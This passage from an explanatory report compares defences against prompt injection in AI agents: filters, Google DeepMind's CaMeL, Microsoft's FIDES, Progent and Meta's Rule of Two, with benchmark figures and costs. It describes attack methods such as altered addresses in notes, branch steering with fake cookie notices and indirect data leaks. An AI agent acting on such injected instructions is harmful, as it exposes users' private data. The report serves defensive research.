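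With auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But the average success rate without safeguards was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models. The models resisted almost every attempt on their own, so this test provides very little evidence about how well the filters work.

The comparison with OpenAI has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7, which gave Claude no obvious advantage. But Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish the results, and OpenAI has not released a comparable test.

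## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Filters try to recognise poisoned input. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that some of it will deceive a model and limits the harm the deceived model can do. In a 2026 test on five models, an attacker who kept revising the injections succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed was 25 to 51 percentage points lower with CaMeL. CaMeL also does not keep false statements out of an agent's answers.

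### A planner that never reads the email

CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to divide an agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that the software can store whatever the quarantined model extracts, such as an email address, in a named variable. The planner can pass that variable to the email tool without reading its contents, so an injection inside it cannot reach the planner.

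Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a gap in this arrangement and described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. Nothing in the notes can add a step to the plan, but someone who can edit them can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent then sends the document to a stranger.

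CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Based on the account by Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it would handle Bob's document like this:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
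2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels the notes with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and address. The interpreter marks both as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own label.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a fixed rule that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is on the user's list, the email goes out. Otherwise, the software asks the user.

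If an attacker has replaced Bob's address, the quarantined model is completely deceived, but the fifth step still stops the email. Rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording. However, the interpreter can't identify Bob's real address, so if that address is new to the user, the software stops that email too and leaves the decision to the user. An attacker could also change the document's name so that Bob receives a confidential file. A good rule therefore has to check who may read the document as well as who will receive it.

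### What the protection costs

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to the review *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026). None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

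CaMeL lowered task completion much more in the tests reported in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used smaller models and three of AgentDojo's four applications. The tests also included filters, so the results allow a direct comparison with CaMeL. The attacker revised each injection six times, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, then the success rate of the revised attacks.

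| Model | No defence | Prompt Guard 2 | PIGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7%, 52.4% | 63.2%, 49.4% | 43.9%, 28.0% | 26.3%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2%, 8.7% | 84.2%, 5.1% | 47.4%, 5.1% | 52.6%, 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2%, 34.7% | 63.2%, 30.1% | 33.3%, 4.6% | 28.1%, 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5%, 16.5% | 89.5%, 16.5% | 45.6%, 10.5% | 38.6%, 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2%, 1.8% | 68.4%, 1.0% | 47.4%, 0.8% | 40.4%, 0.5% |

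Prompt Guard 2 reduced task completion only slightly but stopped few attacks. PIGuard reduced it almost as much as CaMeL on most models and let more attacks through. On GPT-5.4-mini, agents completed more tasks with CaMeL than with PIGuard, and fewer attacks succeeded. But CaMeL's benefit depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so CaMeL lowered the attack success rate by only about one point while reducing task completion by 30 points.

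CaMeL's design rules out some tasks. For example, it cannot do everything on a user's to-do list, because the steps are in text that the planner never reads. Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on these tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks by Ma and colleagues succeeded in 79% of the cases in which the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 32% of those in which the request specified everything.

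Agents that work from screenshots are harder still, because the planner cannot see the screen and must plan for everything that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) later tested a CaMeL agent, which succeeded on only a few tasks. The newer isolated design in that test used 7.5 times as many planning tokens as an ordinary agent, before any discount for repeated text.

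### FIDES, a related design from Microsoft

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which also hides outside text from the planner but lets it plan one step at a time. Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. FIDES uses one label for trust and another for secrecy, and data derived from several sources inherits the restrictions of all of them. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. If Ana, Bob and Cleo may read one document, and Bob, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cleo may receive a summary of both.

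FIDES can also give the planner a small, controlled amount of information from outside text. When a user asks the agent to add any meeting request in an email to the calendar, the planner has to know whether the email contains one. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no. An attacker can make it give the wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner.

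Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. After correcting the benchmark's scoring errors, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off and none with them on. Hiding the text therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the rules stopped the rest. With no attack, FIDES completed 59% of office tasks, 41% of travel tasks, 53% of banking tasks and 48% of Slack tasks. The ordinary agent completed 70% to 99%, depending on the application. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

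Many of the failures were by design, such as when a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent read. Ma and colleagues left out the office application, which probably made CaMeL look less useful in their tests than it would have on the full benchmark.

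### False facts and imperfect rules

These designs restrict actions, so an attack that only changes what the agent writes can still work. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from its goals.

If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that lists the wrong bank account number, a CaMeL rule can hold the payment until the user confirms it, because the number came from outside text. But the rule also delays payment of every genuine bill from a new payee, and if the user asks only for a summary, the summary will include the false number.

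An attacker can also exploit choices that the planner has already allowed, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put fake cookie notices in advertisements, and the agent clicked them because its plan included closing cookie notices. They had left out CaMeL's rules about data because the same click might close a notice or open a hostile site. By contrast, a rule for an email tool can at least check the recipient.

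Information can also leak through an agent's choice of actions. Suppose a plan opens a public web page only if a private file mentions a merger. The page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit, even though the agent sent no text from the file. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition.

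Someone also has to write the rules. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a rule that checked only the destination allowed secret data to leave through an approved channel. A stricter rule that required an exact text blocked both attacks in a small trial, but it also blocked both harmless runs because a line break did not match the characters that represent one in code. A corrected version allowed the harmless runs and still blocked the attacks. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, because it would have needed extensive new rules for each application. In earlier tests on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks, so the result is weak evidence that it can protect a working agent.

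### How well the designs have stood up to attackers

Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs rests mostly on static tests, which also made filters look strong until Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty's group thinks a fixed rule is probably harder to beat than a detector, because the attacker has to do harm through actions the rule permits, not just fool a classifier. But the group found no standard, independent adaptive test of these designs.

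Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. On a weak 7-billion-parameter agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this attack may have been weak, since disguising the request probably made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed during attacks from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind and benefits if fixed rules prove stronger than filters.

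AutoDojo partly fills the gap for CaMeL, but its attacker did not know which defence it faced and could only revise the text of its attack, which is what CaMeL is built to withstand. A harder test would target CaMeL's rules, its indirect leaks and the user who approves doubtful actions.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

Willison objects to filters because an attacker looks for whatever gets through. He considers even a detector that catches 99% of injections inadequate, writing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If websites had stopped only 99% of SQL injection attacks, attackers would have broken into them almost at once. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) therefore called the 11.2% attack success rate that remained with Anthropic's first browser safeguards "a catastrophic failure rate".

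This argument is strongest when an attacker can try repeatedly and one success can cause serious harm. It is weaker when the attacker can send only one email, or when the attack is a stock phrase on a public web page. The argument also applies in part to CaMeL, because its rules can be wrong and its users can approve the wrong action. Willison shares this worry, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

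Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests restricting an agent's permissions instead of trying to make detection perfect. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that has all three.

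An email assistant, for example, normally has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. The best argument for the rule is that developers can apply it now, without rebuilding the agent around a planner and an interpreter, and that it limits the damage even when an injection succeeds.

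The rule works only if developers know everything an agent can do. EchoLeak got data out of Copilot, which a developer might have thought lacked the third property because it could not send emails. Meta also acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without thinking, that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an answer, and that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will not fit the rule.

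Companies that sell agents mostly argue for filters as one layer of defence among several. Meta recommends Prompt Guard as a complement to its rule. Anthropic's browser pilot let users restrict the sites Claude could visit and asked them to confirm risky actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour fixed rules, also accept that filters are useful as one layer.

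The case for this approach is that many people want agents with all three properties, and CaMeL would refuse much of the work they want done. A filter is less of a burden and can stop crude attacks before they reach the other controls. It can also catch an instruction to distort a summary, which a rule about actions does not cover. The realistic alternative is often a tired person clicking "approve". In Anthropic's test, its automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But Anthropic had inserted those commands without trying to fool the check, so the test does not show how well it would stop attackers who adapt, which was Willison's concern.
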